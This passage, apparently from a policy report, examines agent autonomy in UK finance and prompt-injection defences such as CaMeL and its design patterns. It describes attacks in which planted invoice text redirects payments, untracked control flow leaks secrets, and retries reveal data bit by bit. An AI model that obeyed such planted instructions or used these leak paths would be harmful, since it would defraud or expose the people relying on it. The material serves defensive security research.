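Attitudes can also change much faster than rules. According to PYMNTS (2026), 98.3% of chief product officers surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, but only 63.3% did in November. Such a large drop in three months may partly reflect a difference in who answered the survey. If even half of it reflects a real change in attitudes, better models or more experience with them are more likely causes than regulation.

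### How much autonomy British financial firms allow

The newest figures from a heavily regulated industry come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on October 26. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

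| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Agents that write to customers automatically were more common, at 16% of firms, and would reach 34% if firms carried out their plans. But no more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

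The figure for full autonomy was also 2% in the previous survey, in 2024. The Stack reports that the 2024 figure referred to individual uses of AI, not to firms, so we can't tell from the two figures whether autonomy has grown.

Almost all the firms (94%) had a firmwide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if firms were complying mainly for show, since writing a policy takes less work than running a monitoring system. The gap could also be innocent, because a firm whose only agent drafts internal memos may not need much monitoring.

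### Separating regulation from ordinary caution

Regulation and ordinary caution both predict that few banks will let an agent move money freely. A researcher could separate the two by comparing firms that could lose the same amount but face different rules. Suppose a bank and a biscuit company each use an agent to pay suppliers, and a fraudulent invoice would cost either of them $88,000. If 80% of banks hold payments to new accounts for approval but only 40% of biscuit companies do, regulation is a plausible reason for the difference. Ordinary caution is enough to explain the practice if the share is 80% in both industries.

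The closest real comparison comes from trading. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all bar AI from deciding trades by itself. Bank examiners oversee JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs but not Citadel and Bridgewater, which manage hedge funds. All four could lose a great deal of money on a bad trade, so their shared restriction favors the explanation based on stakes. The evidence is weak, though, because four firms are very few and hedge funds have regulators of their own.

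Larger surveys from 2026 don't compare sectors that have different rules but where errors would be equally serious. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* summarizes a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. Manufacturing may lag because an agent's mistake can stop a production line, or because many respondents don't have a factory. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, draws on 3,503 interviews with a representative sample of businesses, but it is about AI adoption in general. A simple comparison between sectors wouldn't separate the effect of rules from the effect of how serious an error would be, because sectors such as hotels and hospitals differ in both.

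The other approach is to compare agents before and after a rule changes. SS1/23, Britain's rules on model risk at banks, took effect in May 2024. In a summary of a discussion with firms, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reports that SS1/23 had made boards more aware of model risk, required significantly more staff and raised costs. Firms were also arguing about what counts as a model, and had an incentive to classify systems in whichever way reduced their work. The rule changed what banks documented, but it is unknown whether it changed any agent's permissions.

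The best direct testimony comes from roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that internal risk teams were cautious about AI, possibly because of a shortage of expertise or a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively, and that this caution might delay its use. Several said that data protection assessments, which the law sometimes requires, slowed deployment. Participants still supported the existing rules, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Speaking to their own regulator may have led them to criticize the rules less, but they had little reason to invent the delays.

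US regulators removed agents from their model-risk guidance in April 2026. Comparing American banks' agents before and after the change with those of British banks could provide a cleaner test of regulation's effect, but no such study seems to exist yet.

Regulation's effect is easiest to see where compliance and reliability favor different designs. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, generally after testing the strongest ones they could get. The other three had constraints such as the cost of running a model at high volume or rules against sharing sensitive data. A firm that cared only about accuracy wouldn't give up a better model to comply with data-sharing rules, or remove the dates from a discharge summary before the model reads it. Regulation therefore probably explains a good deal about where data goes, which vendor runs the model and what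 the firm records. It explains less about why agents take few steps and wait for approval, because firms had strong reasons to want that anyway.

### What security researchers would build

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some hidden instructions will fool the model. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

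| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Ask for an action on the list that should not be available |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the wording of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a fake invoice counted as a real one |
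| Dual model | One model has tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Make the reading model return the wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Hide instructions in the material the agent retrieves |

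All six make the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They also warn that asking users to confirm each sensitive action can backfire, since tired users approve unsafe ones.

Some regulated firms have arrived at similar designs. Wells Fargo's assistant is close to an action selector, because its model only identifies which of the bank's services a customer wants. The fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found partly resemble planning before execution. But their developers mostly wanted predictable results, and a fixed sequence of stages doesn't by itself stop a hidden instruction from changing what the agent does within a stage.

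PCI DSS and HIPAA classify text mainly by how sensitive it is, while researchers working on defenses against prompt injection classify it by who could have written it. A card number is highly sensitive but can't give an agent instructions. A public product listing contains no secrets, so neither rule keeps it away from a shopping agent, but it could contain malicious instructions and may be the most dangerous text the agent reads.

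### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known attempt to build an agent around who wrote what is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends the dual-model design that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an assistant that sends emails. The same steps would work for a bank employee who tells an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

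1. A planning model sees the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with lines that fetch the invoice, find the account number and amount, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a line requires someone to read the invoice, the interpreter passes it to a second model that has no tools. This reading model must answer in a set format, such as an account number. The planning model never sees the invoice or the answer.
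4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from the invoice inherits the invoice's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the bank's policy. The policy might allow a payment to an account on the supplier list and require a person's approval for any other.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no line that sends email. If the instruction causes the reading model to return a thief's account number, the plan alone doesn't prevent the theft, because it includes making a payment. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL catches the problem at the last step, because the account number came from the invoice and isn't on the approved list.

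CaMeL can't verify that the bank owes the money. A dishonest supplier already on the list could bill for 500 kettles it never delivered, and the payment would go through unless the policy also compared the invoice with the purchase order.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks with planted attacks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which is a modest loss for a defense that blocks a whole class of attack.

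Policy checks can reduce task completion much more on the tasks a bank cares about. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. This is probably because paying a bill often means using an account number from the bill, which a strict policy should flag. A bank could recover some of those tasks by keeping a good supplier list or sending the doubtful ones to a person. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that maintaining the policies and approving exceptions both burden users.

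Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A malicious program could mark a customer as rich, remove the mark if the balance is below some threshold, and then send an email if the mark is still there. When the balance is high, the line that removes the mark doesn't run, so CaMeL never tags the mark as depending on the secret balance. It therefore allows the email, which reveals that the customer is rich. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that it doesn't track, so an attacker could learn a secret a little at a time by seeing which attempts CaMeL blocks.

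Their alternative tracks every value and comes with computer-checked proofs that it enforces its policies. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proofs cover only enforcement, so a badly chosen policy could still permit a harmful payment.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows why tracking is necessary. It describes an agent that drafts a reply to an attacker's email and has access to the user's private notes. Even when only a model without tools reads the email, a hidden instruction can make that model quote the notes in its draft, which the agent then sends as planned. A law firm's agent could leak a defense strategy to the other side this way without making an unplanned tool call. If the software tags the notes as private, the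 draft gets the same tag, and a policy can block the agent from sending it. *SPA* (2026) extends this control to agents that keep information between requests.

Some defenses check each action instead. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for one of them, Task Shield, which tests whether each tool call serves the user's goal. On AgentDojo, it let 2.07% of attacks through and completed 69.79% of tasks. At that attack success rate, a criminal who sent 1,000 malicious invoices could expect about 20 to work. Willison likewise argues that a defense that is right 99% of the time is not good enough against attackers, though he admits that he is enthusiastic about CaMeL partly because it builds on his own idea.

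### What the four regimes leave out

The table compares these protections with what binding requirements and guidance encourage for payment cards, health records, bank models and legal confidentiality.

| Protection | Payment cards | Health privacy | US bank guidance | Legal privilege and lawyers' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model less sensitive data | Strongly encouraged | Encouraged, with exceptions for treatment | Little emphasis | Encouraged through separate client files |
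| A contract that binds the model's provider | Yes | Required for identifiable records | Yes, as with other vendors | Yes |
| Narrow permissions | Yes | Yes, by role | Yes | Yes, by client matter |
| Testing whether the agent's answers are right | Little emphasis | No | Clear for conventional models, vague for agents | The lawyer must check them |
| Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text | No | No | No | No |
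| Tracking which values came from untrusted text | No | No | No | No |

The PCI Security Standards Council's advice to guard against malicious input comes closest to the last two rows. But a firm could follow that advice by installing a filter for suspicious phrases, the kind of defense researchers trust least. None of the four regimes specifically calls for testing whether an agent pursues aims of its own. The Council's suggestion to plan for the AI as a malicious insider helps a firm prepare for that problem but doesn't involve checking for it.

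It may be sensible that no rule requires CaMeL itself, because researchers found weaknesses in it within a year, and a standard that named it would soon have been out of date. A rule could instead require a result, such as that no text in an invoice can change who receives the payment, and let the firm choose how to achieve it.

The existing rules could still help designs like CaMeL spread by accident. Willison notes that the reading model's task is easier than the planning model's, so the reading model can be smaller and run on the user's machine. A hospital could then send only a doctor's request to a cloud provider and keep the patient's record on its own server. The hospital might adopt the design to protect privacy and also get better resistance to prompt injection.

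### Projects that never start and tools nobody approved

Surveys of deployed agents leave out the ones that firms abandoned. If a hospital drops a project because the vendor won't sign a business associate agreement, that agent can't be among the 86 systems Pan and colleagues studied. The remaining agents may look cautious partly because firms never launched the bolder ones. In the British survey, about 6% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had no agents and didn't plan to have any within a year. Firms with little interest in AI may not have filled it in.

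A firm that avoids agents prevents the harm they could do, but its staff still have to do the work, and some will use whatever AI tools they have on their phones. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. That share is too large to ignore, although many of those uses were presumably harmless and Microsoft sells employers an approved alternative.

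Suppose a hospital rejects an agent that would have sent 100 redacted records a day to a provider under contract. If four doctors each paste five full records a day into a personal chatbot to save time, 20 full records a day go to companies that have no agreement with the hospital. The hospital has no log of these records, and its AI inventory doesn't list the chatbots. Blocking chatbots on the hospital's network won't stop doctors from using them on their phones. An approved tool that is nearly as convenient probably would in most cases, which is a reason not to make that tool too restrictive.

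Requirements may also favor large vendors. Suppose audits, contract lawyers and customers' security questionnaires cost a company that sells agents $300,000 a year. A vendor with 1,000 customers has to recover $300 from each, while a startup with ten has to recover $30,000 from each or skip the work and give up selling to hospitals and banks. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that contract negotiations were slow because AI providers varied in how well they understood regulated firms' obligations. A large provider can hire people who understand those obligations.

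An earlier privacy law provides evidence of this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. They report that websites' use of vendors fell by 15% in the following week, and that concentration among vendors rose by 17% because sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Advertising trackers are easier to drop than a bank's payment agent, so the effect may not be the same size for agents.

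British finance already depends on a few suppliers. According to DIGIT, outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024, and three providers account for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Compliance costs may have contributed to this concentration, but big companies would have an advantage in running large data centers even without regulation.

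A large provider can afford better security than a startup, so choosing a large provider may well make a bank safer. Banks as a group may not be safer, because a faulty update at one provider could affect many of them at once. They would also have trouble spotting the fault. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of the surveyed firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.
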